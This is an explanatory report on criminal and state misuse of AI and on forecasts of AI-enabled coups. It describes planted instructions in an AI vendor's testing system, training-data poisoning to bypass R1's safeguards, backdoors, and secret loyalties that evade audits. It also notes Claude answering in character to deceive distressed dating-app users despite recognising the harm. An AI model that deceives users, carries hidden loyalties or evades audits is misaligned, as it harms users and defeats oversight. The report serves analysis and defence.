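Christina Chapman of Arizona ran a laptop farm of more than 90 machines from her home. She also sent 49 laptops and other devices abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Woman Gets Eight Years for Part in $17m North Korean Scheme*. The operation used the stolen identities of 68 Americans and brought in $17.1 million.

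Accounts differ on whether workers got jobs at all 309 American companies in the case or only sought them. The Record's *Arizona woman sentenced to 8.5 years for running North Korean laptop farm* reports that prosecutors said Chapman helped workers obtain jobs at the companies, while Gerut (2025) writes that workers "sought" jobs there. Infosecurity Magazine adds two foreign companies. The revenue averages about $55,000 per company, well under a year's pay in the six-figure roles that The Record describes. Many of the jobs must therefore have been short, or some of the companies never paid anyone.

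The employers included a car maker, an aerospace manufacturer and a large television network. Workers also tried and failed to get into two government agencies, Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Federal Protective Service, according to WYSU (2025).

Chapman pleaded guilty to wire fraud, money laundering and identity theft, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. Fortune (2025) reports that she also had to forfeit $284,000 intended for the North Koreans and pay $176,850, the amount she had charged them. Her fee was about 1% of what the operation earned. She claimed to have helped unwittingly, but it is hard to believe she was unaware of the fraud, because she kept notes on which company and stolen identity went with each laptop. The notes do not show whether she knew where the workers came from.

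### Prosecutions and sanctions in 2026

| Case | Period | Companies | Stolen or compromised identities | Revenue | Legal step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman, Arizona | FBI raid in 2023 | 309 American, 2 foreign | 68 | $17.1 million | Eight and a half years, July 2025 |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, New Jersey | About 2021 to October 2024 | More than 100 | At least 80 | More than $5 million | Nine years, and seven years eight months, April 2026 |
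| Michael Bostelle, Juan Pena and others | 2019 to about July 2025 | More than 70 | 25 | About $3 million | Charged, October 2026 |

In the Wang case, two men set up shell companies with no staff or business. These companies made the workers look like employees of American firms and collected the workers' pay. Help Net Security's *Two US nationals jailed over scheme that generated $5 million* (2026) reports that Kejia Wang travelled to China in 2023 and met an associate he knew to be North Korean. He later supervised at least five facilitators. Over several weeks in early 2024, one overseas participant entered an American defence contractor's systems and obtained export-controlled technical data.

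Prosecutors have not yet proved the October 2026 charges. They allege that operators in China directed the scheme and that an American recruited and trained others to lend their names, according to Vicens's *DOJ arrests two, seizes 187 devices in North Korean laptop farm crackdown*. In late September, the FBI searched more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas and seized about 187 devices.

In July 2026 Hemmen said that the FBI had just identified a North Korean working remotely for a US federal agency, and called the case "a little bit baffling". Federal News Network's *FBI investigating North Korean remote IT staffer working for US agency* (2026) cites experts who think the person was probably a contractor, since direct employees go through much stricter identity checks. This is plausible given an earlier case, in which a Maryland man received 15 months in prison for letting a North Korean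 in China do software work for the Federal Aviation Administration.

The US Treasury imposed sanctions in March 2026 on facilitators in North Korea, Vietnam, Laos and Spain. On 28 October it added ten people and one organisation, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions 10 People and One Entity* (2026). Reuters' *US sanctions N. Korean network accused of defrauding businesses* (2026) reports that Australia and the European Union imposed their own North Korea measures the same month. Sanctions are based on a government's own findings, which no court has tested.

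### How much money, and where it goes

The US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* puts the revenue at nearly $800 million in 2024 but does not explain the estimate. Fortune reported up to $600 million a year in 2025. Prosecutors documented about $25 million over several years in the three cases in the table, far less than either figure.

The October sanctions allow a rough check of the official total of $800 million a year. Greig (2026), in *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*, reports that six named workers had earned at least $750,000 since 2025, or about $70,000 each per year. At that rate, reaching the official total would take more than 11,000 workers, and the FBI refers only to "thousands". Most workers may earn more than these six, the Treasury may have traced only part of the six workers'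 income, or the official total may be too high.

The evidence that the money reaches the North Korean state is strong. The FBI estimates the government's share at 85–90%, and the US Treasury has named the managers and money changers who move it. Officials say the money pays for nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. The best support for this is that the same organisations handle IT workers and military procurement. The Treasury identifies Korea Sobaeksu Trading Company as a front for the Munitions Industry Department, which oversees the nuclear programme, and says the company's network moved IT workers abroad and bought goods for that programme. Amnokgang, another North Korean company, manages IT workers and procures military technology.

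None of this evidence links a particular salary to a particular weapon. dpa-AFX's *187 Computer Devices Used By NKorean IT Workers Seized* says the revenue in the Ohio case "is believed" to have gone to sanctioned organisations. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of states that tracks breaches of the UN sanctions, reports that at least part of the earnings supports state aims that include weapons, building projects and consumer goods. The exact split matters less than it seems, because earnings spent on building projects free other money for weapons. Still, the evidence does not show that every dollar funds weapons.

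### How much AI has added

The scheme began before the AI tools existed, when stolen identities, willing helpers and competent programmers were enough to get workers hired. The US Justice Department alleges that one group of workers and helpers operated from about April 2018. Three US departments issued an advisory about such workers in May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT, and the FBI raided Chapman's home the following year.

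North Korea used to train its IT workers for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could send. Anthropic argues that AI has since removed the need for these workers to be competent programmers. The workers it observed seemed unable to write code, fix errors or communicate professionally without Claude. Anthropic's example prompts, which it labels as simulated, include questions about how to use Outlook and what a smiley emoticon means.

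If this is right, the uplift is large, because people who could not have done these jobs now hold them. But Anthropic saw only what the workers asked Claude, and skilled programmers also hand routine work to AI. A worker who needed no help would not appear in the data. Anthropic relied on public reporting when it said that these workers hold jobs at Fortune 500 companies. Its claim that each can now hold several jobs at once is an inference, though a sensible one. The evidence that the workers needed help with English is stronger, because someone who asks what a colleague's remark about a picnic means probably doesn't understand it.

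The range of jobs also suggests that AI gives these workers abilities they would otherwise lack. The security company Huntress has seen North Korean applicants move into healthcare, sales and marketing, according to TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes*. A marketing writer cannot hide weak English behind working code, as a programmer can. The state also seems to value AI's help. Greig reports that First Financial and Technical Development Center, the organisation sanctioned in October, helped workers use AI when applying for jobs.

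Counts of cases are weaker evidence. Mondaq's *Hidden In Plain Sight*, an alert by the law firm Holland & Knight, cites a 220% one-year rise in the number of companies infiltrated. CrowdStrike identified two new cases a day in September 2026 (Volz, *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream*). Investigators were looking much harder by then, so part of any rise may reflect better detection. The start-up Endorsed claims that half of remote IT applications fit North Korean fraud patterns (Gerut, 2026, *Half of remote IT job applications now carry North Korean fraud patterns*). Applications that fit these patterns may not come from North Korea, and Endorsed has a commercial interest in the problem.

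The most detailed count is from the security company Material Security, and was reported in Help Net Security's *Suspected North Korean IT workers reached onboarding at companies with open data* (2026). Over a year, the company saw 2,429 suspected false personas contact the organisations it monitors. Of these, 1,100 reached an interview or a later stage, and 27 reached onboarding, when a company makes an offer, runs background checks or issues equipment. Almost half got at least as far as an interview, which suggests that their written material is convincing. AI could explain this, but there is no comparable count from before AI was in use.

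AI has probably expanded the scheme mainly by making it easier for the workers to apply for jobs and hide poor English. It is unknown how many of them need AI to do the job.

### Victim and cover at once

The deceived employer pays a salary to someone using a false identity, and may also lose data and have to repair its systems. Companies in the Wang case reported at least $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and related damage. The US Treasury can also impose civil penalties on employers that breach sanctions, even unknowingly, because liability is strict.

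Because the worker has a company email address and login, colleagues and clients assume that somebody has already checked the worker's identity. Other companies along a chain of contracts make the same assumption. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX Systems, told Lyngaas that staffing agencies unknowingly vouch for the workers, and that some workers join subcontractors to reach larger targets.

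British Columbia's provincial government may have been one such target. Journalists at the Canadian broadcaster CBC concluded that as many as four North Koreans had worked for it through an IT staffing firm, some for up to two years. When the journalists filed a request for information, the province first replied that it had no record of the workers. It also declined an interview.

The job also makes the worker harder for AI companies to detect, since most of the requests are ordinary programming work. Anthropic found the accounts through public reporting and information from partners, not because the requests looked dangerous. This is still misuse, because the worker is using Claude to commit fraud.

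### Which hiring checks work

Recruiters have devised quick interview tests to spot impostors. Human Resources Director's *North Korean scammers are getting hired, then holding companies to ransom* (2026) describes asking the candidate to insult North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un. CzechCrunch's *Falešných AI profilů v náboru do firem přibývá* suggests asking what the temperature is outside, or having the candidate wave a hand in front of their face, which blurs the image produced by weaker face-swapping software. These tests are free but will soon be outdated, because better software can handle the hand movement and an American paid to stand in for the candidate will readily insult Kim Jong Un.

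Mismatches in the employer's own records are harder to avoid, because the laptop has to go somewhere and the salary has to reach an account. Kim lists four warning signs:

- The worker wants the laptop sent to an address that does not match their stated location.
- The camera is always broken.
- The worker changes the payment account soon after starting.
- The login times do not fit the time zone.

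Honest people also move house and change banks, so a single sign proves little. Kim points out that personnel, IT and payroll staff may each notice one sign without telling the others.

Comparing applicants across companies has caught many suspected workers, and it reveals overlaps that a firm checking only its own applicants will miss. Material Security found 41% of its suspected North Korean personas at more than one organisation, and one at 19. Of the 27 personas that reached onboarding, 18 were also in a hiring process elsewhere.

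Thorough identity checks probably also help. They may be why Chapman's workers failed to enter the two federal agencies, although the published accounts do not include the reason. The case of the contractor found in 2026 suggests that such checks protect only the jobs they cover. Employers also have to obey discrimination law, as Holland & Knight warns. A company that treated a Korean name or an accent as a warning sign would mostly turn away honest applicants and miss the workers who use American names.

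Because some workers will get past screening, Material Security advises companies to limit what a new account can open. One company where a suspected worker had recently reached onboarding had about 400,000 files containing Social Security numbers, and any employee, or anyone with a link, could read 68% of them.

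## Businesses used by criminal groups and by the Aum Shinrikyo movement

The employers in the North Korean cases were real businesses, and the fraud came from outside. Criminals also set up their own businesses. In one case from Anthropic's September 2026 report, the business sold the fraud directly to its customers. In another, thieves used an innocent customer as cover.

### Dating apps run mostly by AI

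An app studio in China (GTG-15001) used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps, which it aimed at users in the United States and advertised as fully human. About three quarters of the profiles users saw were personas run by Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people.

Users had a limited allowance for matching and messaging and bought more with in-app coins, so the studio earned more from longer conversations. It instructed the personas never to reveal that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each user through a fixed series of conversational stages. Other software generated fake likes and profile visitors and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot.

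The studio divided the work among several AI models and a group of paid workers.

| Who or what | Job |
|---|---|
| Claude | Wrote the personas' messages without human help |
| A small model from another developer | Suggested replies for the paid workers, rated faces for attractiveness and screened photos and voices |
| An image-editing model | Made profile pictures |
| Paid workers | Made live video calls and followed users on social media |

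The workers made the apps believable, because a user who had spoken to one real person on video had less reason to doubt the other profiles. The workers' own messages were partly automated too, as the small model offered three replies and the worker tapped one.

Claude wrote roughly 2.36 million messages in the two weeks, or almost 170,000 a day. If a person could type one message a minute, which is a guess, they would write 480 in eight hours, so the studio would have needed about 350 people working every day to match Claude's output. The studio kept people for the jobs Claude couldn't do.

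Unlike a front company, the studio had no other activity to hide. Users got the conversations they paid for, but not with the humans they had been promised. Anthropic doesn't say how much they spent, so their losses are unknown.

The studio had to hide the deception from the companies it relied on. Part of the apps' code ran only while Apple or Google was reviewing them. The studio varied the names in the code so that automatic checks would not link the apps to one another, and it could switch off a payment window that sent money to outside processors. It accessed Claude through Chinese resellers and throwaway accounts.

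To Anthropic, the studio's standing instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app. Such apps are legal, and their characters often stay in role. The fraud was in the advertising and the charges, which did not appear in the conversations. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, however, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but still answered in character. In some of these, the user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. The case counts as misuse because people designed the deception, but Claude had enough information to stop in those exchanges.

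Anthropic (2025) had already described a romance-scam bot, which its maker offered to other scammers for writing messages. The studio used existing techniques but ran the whole business itself, on a much larger scale.

### How a stolen key makes a customer the cover

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it unless they pay. Reuters calls it one of the most prolific in cybercrime. Anthropic disrupted several groups of suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, which it tracks together as GTG-50014. These groups used Claude to break into companies and, in several intrusions, also stole the victims' keys to AI services.

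A company that builds a product on an AI model receives an access key, a long string of characters that its software sends with each request. The provider uses the key to decide whether to answer and which customer to bill and log the request under. A thief who copies the key can use the model without opening an account, giving a name or paying. The thief's requests appear to come from the customer and are mixed in with the customer's own.

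The attackers used one stolen key for about three weeks to compromise a French retail chain, probe an online identity platform and continue an attack on a non-profit organisation. One of them also worked on an online shop for stolen payment cards. The provider recorded all this activity under the company that owned the key, so that company could have been billed for it or lost its account.

Anthropic says a stolen AI key gives a thief something to sell, computing power at somebody else's expense, and cover. The cover is better than a false identity in one respect, because the key's owner may have been a customer for years, while a new account in an invented name has no history. But it is less secure, since the owner can notice unfamiliar charges and cancel the key at any time. This key worked for three weeks, which suggests that nobody recognised the extra traffic for most of that time.

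Keys are often easy to find because developers leave them in published software. One French-speaking operator used ten rented cloud machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys. Another actor, GTG-50029, wrote a scanner that looked for keys in public software packages, then switched between the stolen keys so that its requests blended in with the owners' requests.

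Some criminals steal access to AI models from AI companies or their customers. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking actor who had previously extorted hotel-booking and financial companies, planted malicious instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system. This exposed the system's access keys for several AI providers, and the actor began using them in place of its own. It then tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed. Another group, GTG-50021, advertised cheap access to Claude but gave customers a different model. The software those customers installed stole their Anthropic logins, which the group sold to real resellers.

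Anthropic says that in every case involving ShinyHunters and GTG-50020, the thieves took the keys from its customers and did not break into Anthropic's own systems. The company has an interest in saying this, but the methods it describes are consistent with the claim.

The suspected affiliates also used respectable appearances in other ways. One claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that it also infiltrated and extorted. Companies pay these bounties to outside researchers who report security flaws, and may know little about the people they pay. The card shop used a web address that imitated the French national police, though Anthropic thinks this was branding and not a trap for victims.

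The attackers took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment-card records. After breaching a software company, an affiliate extracted data belonging to about 200 of the company's customers. The affiliate also copied login tokens for more than 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Criminals were robbing software suppliers to reach their customers before AI agents existed. The clearest gain from AI is in breadth, because Claude could work out each unfamiliar network for an operator who often did not understand it.

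### How many criminal networks use legal businesses

Organised crime used companies long before it used AI. The latest count comes from Europol, the EU's police agency, whose *Decoding the EU's most threatening criminal networks* (2026) identified 731 such networks and found that 85% of them use legal business structures. One of them, linked to the Ecuadorian cartel Los Lobos, hid drugs in the cargo of fruit exporters. In another case, tobacco smugglers used an Italian company to avoid port inspections.

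Using a legal business does not always mean owning one. Eunews (2024) reported the breakdown from Europol's earlier study, in which the total was 86%:

- 63% of the networks owned companies or had infiltrated them at a high level, for instance through executives.
- 16% had infiltrated them at a low level.
- 7% used companies that did not know about it.

Like the companies in the smallest group, the owner of a stolen AI key has no guilty employee for the police to find.

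The share has hardly changed in two years, even though 76% of the 821 networks on the 2024 list have dropped off and 533 of the present 731 are new. Police action may have removed particular gangs without making legal companies any less useful to their successors. However, some countries may have changed which networks they report, which limits the comparison. Europol also found that networks that stayed on the list were more likely to set up companies than those that dropped off. This fits the idea that a business helps a network survive, but long-lived networks have also had more time to set one up.

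The 85% figure applies only to the networks that police consider most threatening, and it doesn't measure AI use. Jürgen Ebner, Europol's acting head, said at the launch in June 2026 that all crime "is accelerated by AI and technology", according to Euronews (2026). Europol's report also argues that AI and technology increase the speed and scale of crime and lower barriers to entry, but it does not count how many networks use AI inside the companies they control.

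### Aum Shinrikyo's companies

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious movement led by Shoko Asahara. On 20 March 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground. The attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. No AI was involved, but the movement's history is useful because it had money, scientists and real companies and still fell far short of its aims.

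Members gave the movement their savings and often their labour. Its best-known business, Mahaposya, sold cheap personal computers, which members could assemble for little or no pay. Money from sales and donations was interchangeable, so the computer shops helped fund the weapons programme even if donations paid for a particular delivery of chemicals.

Other companies obtained what the programme needed, and a supplier who checked only that the buyer was a registered company would have found nothing wrong. Hasegawa Chemical bought chemicals, which was normal for a chemical trader but would have looked very odd for a religious group. In 1993 the movement used companies registered in Australia to buy a remote sheep station, where Australian police later found chemical traces of sarin. US Senate investigators who examined the movement's foreign dealings in 1995 described a wide search for equipment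 and technology in several countries.

The movement's computer business continued after the attack. In early 2000, Japanese police said that software firms linked to the movement had worked for about ten government bodies, including the Defence Agency, and more than 80 companies, among them the telephone company NTT. Many of these customers had hired contractors that subcontracted the work, so they did not know who was writing their software. The Defence Agency delayed introducing a new computer system while it investigated.

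The reports established that people linked to the movement could have copied data or planted hidden code, but not that anyone did. The need for money is enough to explain why the movement took the contracts, since it had members to support and had just promised to compensate its victims. The customers had relied on somebody else's checks, as had the organisations that took on North Korean programmers through staffing firms.

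### Why the weapons programme fell short

The most detailed study of the programme is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank. It draws on long interviews with important members, some on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Prisoners may distort their accounts to play down their guilt or explain away their mistakes. Japan executed thirteen members in 2018, so many of these interviews cannot be repeated.

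The biological programme failed. The movement grew a vaccine strain of anthrax, which does not cause the disease in people, and its attempts to use botulinum toxin are not known to have harmed anyone. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, blamed a lack of practical skill. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said, as quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He thought chemical weapons were easier to make, because a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe.

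The movement made sarin and used it to kill people in Matsumoto in 1994. But its leaders wanted to produce it by the tonne, and the plant they built never worked as planned. Members made the batch used in Tokyo in a hurry because they expected a police raid, and it was impure. They also spread it crudely. Purer sarin or a better way of spreading it could have killed many more people.

The companies helped the movement with purchasing, but they did not give it the skill to run a chemical plant. They also could not hide the production. Leaks and foul smells around the movement's main compound led neighbours to complain months before the Tokyo attack.

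*CBRN Annotated Bib*, a survey of the literature on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism, notes that those who discount the danger point to Aum's difficulties, while others cite the movement as a warning. The sceptics have a good argument about skill, since few groups will ever have as much money or as many trained members as Aum, but their argument about motive is weaker. Aum's biological programme was the most extensive by a non-state group ever uncovered, and Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, concludes that repeated failure did not dissuade the movement, which went on to kill people with another weapon.

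AI matters to this dispute because people can use a model to diagnose a failed experiment without being identified or reported. It is uncertain how far written advice can replace laboratory practice. Anthropic says tests clearly showed that its 2025 models were well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer say this about its current models. It has responded with stricter safeguards.

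### Extremists and AI in 2025 and 2026

The documented uses of AI by extremists are much simpler than Aum's programme. Most are propaganda, and a few are attack planning by individuals, which police and court files record better. The EU's annual terrorism report for 2025 described jihadist and right-wing extremists using generative AI to produce propaganda. AI makes text, images and translations easier to produce, but the amount of propaganda does not show whether it recruited anyone.

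On 1 January 2025 a serving US soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, just before the explosives in it went off. Las Vegas police said he had used ChatGPT to look for information about explosives and ammunition. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him publicly available information along with warnings. The FBI treated the death as a suicide by a man with post-traumatic stress, so although the case is evidence of AI use in planning an explosion, it is weak evidence that extremists use AI.

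The bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 fits the description better. The FBI called it terrorism. The bomber, Guy Bartkus, who died in the blast, believed that people should not be born. According to a criminal complaint against an alleged accomplice, Daniel Park, records from an AI chat application showed that a user believed to be Bartkus had asked about explosives, and Park had sent Bartkus about 180 pounds of a chemical used to make them. Park died in custody before a trial could test these allegations. If they are true, Bartkus got information from the chatbot that he might have found elsewhere, and he got the chemical from Park.

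Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, break the danger down in a way that helps to place these cases:

Expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

They judge it "likely or probable" that AI-assisted planning will increase the first two terms, because it gives somebody working alone the adaptability of a human adviser. That phrase means a probability of about 55–75% on the British intelligence scale they use. They call an increase in severity only a "realistic possibility", because carrying out an attack still involves physical obstacles. Both phrases describe the probability of any increase, not its size, so the total effect could be small even if every judgement is correct.

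Both men in the American cases used AI for planning, but the cases can't show that either would have failed or given up without it. Kempkey and colleagues also warn against crediting AI with skills that people teach one another. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. They judge that human skill, not AI knowledge, has spread from war zones so far. They are least confident that AI could help armed groups coordinate with one another, for which they found no precedent.

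Some cybercrime also has political motives. In spring 2026 GTG-50029, the French-speaking actor who switched between stolen keys, used Claude against European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. The actor took about 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform, some of which revealed people's political opinions. Anthropic calls this hacktivism, meaning hacking for a political cause, and does not link it to violence or to an extremist movement. The actor used only stolen keys throughout the month-long campaign, so this one person could hide behind real customers' accounts without registering a company.

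None of these cases involves an extremist group using AI inside a business. The actors listed in Anthropic's September report include state-linked groups, criminals, spyware vendors and politically motivated individuals, but no extremist movement. Extremists have only limited links to criminals who have companies. Europol reports that about 5% of the most threatening criminal networks have some connection with terrorism, usually through individual members rather than an alliance between groups.

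Such a group could also be harder to detect than the people in these cases. Anthropic observes that openly stated malicious intent often indicates an unsophisticated actor. A movement that owned a software firm, as Aum's members did, would have an ordinary business reason to pay for an AI account and make thousands of requests a day, while a lone attacker who asks a chatbot about explosives has no such reason for asking.

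## The argument that a few people could use AI to seize power

Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and companies, but it was a small movement outside the state. People who already run a powerful institution would be much better placed to take over a country. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report published by the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the companies or government projects that build the most advanced AI. They argue that AI could let one of these people seize power with few or no human supporters, even in an established democracy.

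The argument is a forecast about AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. Davidson and colleagues illustrate it with invented scenarios, describe no real attempt, and make no claim about how many powerful people would want to try. None of the misuse documented above was an attempt to take over a state. Lakana 360, the Malian surveillance platform, comes closest, but it serves a junta that already holds power. Plotters keep their plans secret, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence that nobody has considered using AI to seize power.

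### Why rulers need other people

The argument has five steps:

1. Every ruler, even a dictator, depends on soldiers, officials and workers.
2. These people can refuse, which limits what a ruler can do and makes a coup hard to carry out.
3. Sufficiently advanced AI and robots could do their work.
4. Whoever controls those systems could make them obey one person or a small group.
5. A few people could therefore seize power, and keep it, without the cooperation they need today.

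Good historical evidence supports the claim that refusal matters. In October 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Richard Nixon. The next official in line did dismiss him, so a few refusals can fail if someone else is willing to comply. But the departures turned the order into a public scandal.

Tom Davidson, the report's lead author, distinguishes two kinds of coup in episode 46 of AXRP (2025), a podcast about AI risk research. In a military coup, officers use troops to remove the government. In an executive coup, a head of state gradually takes control of the courts, the legislature and other checks, as happened in Venezuela. Davidson thinks mature democracies are well protected against military coups but less so against executive ones.

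Coup plotters can succeed without winning over most of the army. Davidson draws on a book by Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers want above all to avoid fighting one another, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore capture the radio station, announce that the generals support them and occupy important buildings. If nobody contradicts them, each unit concludes that the others have accepted the new government. Davidson says a tenth of the army could succeed this way even if most soldiers preferred the old government, because those soldiers could not safely find out that they were the majority. Open refusal can stop this by showing other units that the outcome is still in doubt.

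### How refusal helped defeat martial law in South Korea

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television late on 3 December 2024. AI played no part in what followed. The army's decree banned political activity, including the National Assembly's, and soldiers and police went to the Assembly building. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members demand it, so Yoon's best chance of keeping it in force was to prevent a vote.

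An officer responsible for the airspace over Seoul delayed the special forces' helicopters because nobody had told him what the flight was for. Members of the Assembly climbed over the fence, staff blocked doors with furniture, and a crowd gathered outside. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, later testified that Yoon had ordered him to break down the door and drag the members out, and that he had not obeyed. Yoon denied giving this order. A colonel in the Capital Defence Command testified that he had received a similar order from his commander and had told a following unit to stop before it reached the building. About two and a half hours after the declaration, all 190 members present voted to end martial law. Yoon lifted it before dawn.

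The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. It said the Assembly had been able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. Few soldiers openly rebelled. The troops flew to the Assembly, and some broke windows to get in, but they moved slowly and avoided force. This gave the members enough time to vote, since they needed only a couple of hours.

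If Yoon had commanded capable robots that put the president's orders above the law, nobody would have asked what the flight was for or stopped a unit on the way. The robots might have cleared the chamber before the vote. Yoon would still have needed civil servants to run the country the next morning and a public willing to go back to work, unless AI had replaced many of those people too.

Robots trained to obey the law could have protected the Assembly better than the soldiers did, by refusing to enter it. But they would have had to decide what the law required, since South Korean presidents may declare martial law in some circumstances and no court had yet ruled on this declaration. Much would have depended on how the robots' designers had told them, long before that night, to treat a disputed order.

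### AI that openly obeys a leader

Davidson and colleagues say an AI workforce has a "singular loyalty" if it obeys one person or a small group. This loyalty can be public and even legal. In their hypothetical example, an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to follow both him and the law without deciding which takes priority when they conflict. In some situations, the robots will then carry out an illegal order.

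They also imagine a popular president who replaces civil servants with AI that prioritizes the president's directives and makes only minimal legal checks. Some officials resign and the press objects, but the courts allow the change. The president could then use the state for surveillance, censorship and the pursuit of opponents without having to persuade thousands of employees to help.

Leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient AI systems, so such systems could be in place before anyone plans a coup. Engineers may also struggle to write a rule that prevents a coup, because a president has real authority, laws conflict, and an AI system may know less than a person about outside events. Someone could give it false news of an invasion, for example. But armies and governments will face close scrutiny when they buy these systems. Leaders also have a selfish reason for restraint, since a machine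 army that obeys whoever is president will also obey their successor.

### Secret loyalties and other ways to corrupt a model

An AI with a secret loyalty has been trained to serve a hidden person or group while appearing to work normally. Davidson and colleagues think the head of a leading AI company is the person most likely to plant one. The plot would begin after AI had replaced most of the company's researchers. The chief executive would tell these AI researchers, which openly obey him, to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, and eventually the army would buy robots that run on one of those later models.

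This would be misuse by the chief executive, although officers whose robots stopped obeying them would experience it as a loss of control. The plot would work only if the loyalty survived several rounds of training and testing and almost nobody was watching the development work. Davidson and colleagues concede that planting a secret loyalty in a prominent model would have been very difficult in 2025, because it would have required a lot of technical work that coworkers could notice.

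Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, classify secret loyalties as a kind of model subversion, in which an attacker embeds harmful behaviour so that the model advances the attacker's interests. They distinguish subversion from sabotage, which only makes a model work worse.

| Kind of subversion | What the model does | Detection and feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic ideological bias | Slants its answers in one political direction | Fairly easy to detect by asking many political questions |
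| Basic backdoor | Works normally until it meets a trigger, such as a phrase or a marker on a battlefield | Harder to detect, because tests may not include the trigger; already feasible |
| Sophisticated secret loyalty | Works out how to help the attacker in many different situations, without needing a trigger | Hardest to detect; beyond the abilities of current models, in Banerjee and Aarne's judgement |

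Attackers would mainly use poisoned training data. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator created a way around the safety rules of R1, a model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, by putting malicious text in public code repositories that the company used for training. Banerjee and Aarne also cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in both a small model and one about 20 times larger. These results concern backdoors, which are much simpler than secret loyalties. An outsider who posts text online cannot control whether the company's filters will remove it, and Banerjee and Aarne doubt that this method is precise enough to create a sophisticated loyalty.

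Banerjee and Aarne rate foreign states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely, but they single out executives because they can override security rules and influence internal reviews. They cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud as a precedent for what can happen when power is concentrated and unaccountable. The precedent is apt because Volkswagen's software recognised official tests and made the engine run more cleanly during them. The fraud lasted for years, and outside researchers began to uncover it when they measured the cars' emissions on the road. The equivalent for AI is to test a model in conditions it does not recognise as a test, which may be harder when the model can reason about its surroundings.

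In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that auditors rarely detected a limited form of secret loyalty even when they knew whom it served, and could hardly detect it at all when they did not.

### Exclusive access to the most capable systems

A plotter could also gain an advantage without robots or hidden loyalties, by having much better AI than everyone else. Davidson and colleagues expect the number of leading developers to shrink, either because costs rise or because a government merges them into one national project. AI that automates AI research could also put one developer far ahead. Nobody has observed such automation, but Davidson estimates a 40% chance that in the first four months after AI research is fully automated, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. That is roughly the gap between GPT-2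 and ChatGPT.

Access may narrow inside a company too. Employees already use models months before the public does, including "helpful-only" versions with few safety restrictions. A company that worries about misuse may withdraw these versions from most of its staff, while its chief executive claims an exemption. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use models internally, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to a new system and gradually start to use it to gain power. It also describes an accidental route, where a government comes to depend on AI for its most important operations.

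Restricting a dangerous model can therefore reduce the risk of criminal misuse but increase the risk that a few people gain too much power. In 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave selected companies access so that they could repair their systems first. This kept the model from criminals and helped some defenders, but it also let a private company decide who could use the model to defend themselves.

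### How many AI workers there could be by 2030

Davidson and colleagues say that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system that matches human experts. They divide the company's computing power by the amount that a human brain is thought to use:

Number of copies = computing power available ÷ computing power of one brain

Davidson and colleagues base the first quantity on a projection by the research institute Epoch AI, in which the largest company has the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the company uses 40% of this capacity. This gives 8 × 10²² operations a second, which they round up to 10²³. Estimates for the brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

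AI can also work all 8,760 hours of the year, while the average American worker works about 1,800, so each copy does the work of almost five people.

| | If a brain uses 10¹⁷ operations a second | If a brain uses 10¹³ |
|---|---|---|
| Copies, with the rounded figure | 1 million | 10 billion |
| Copies, without rounding | 800,000 | 8 billion |
| Equivalent full-time workers, without rounding | About 4 million | About 39 billion |

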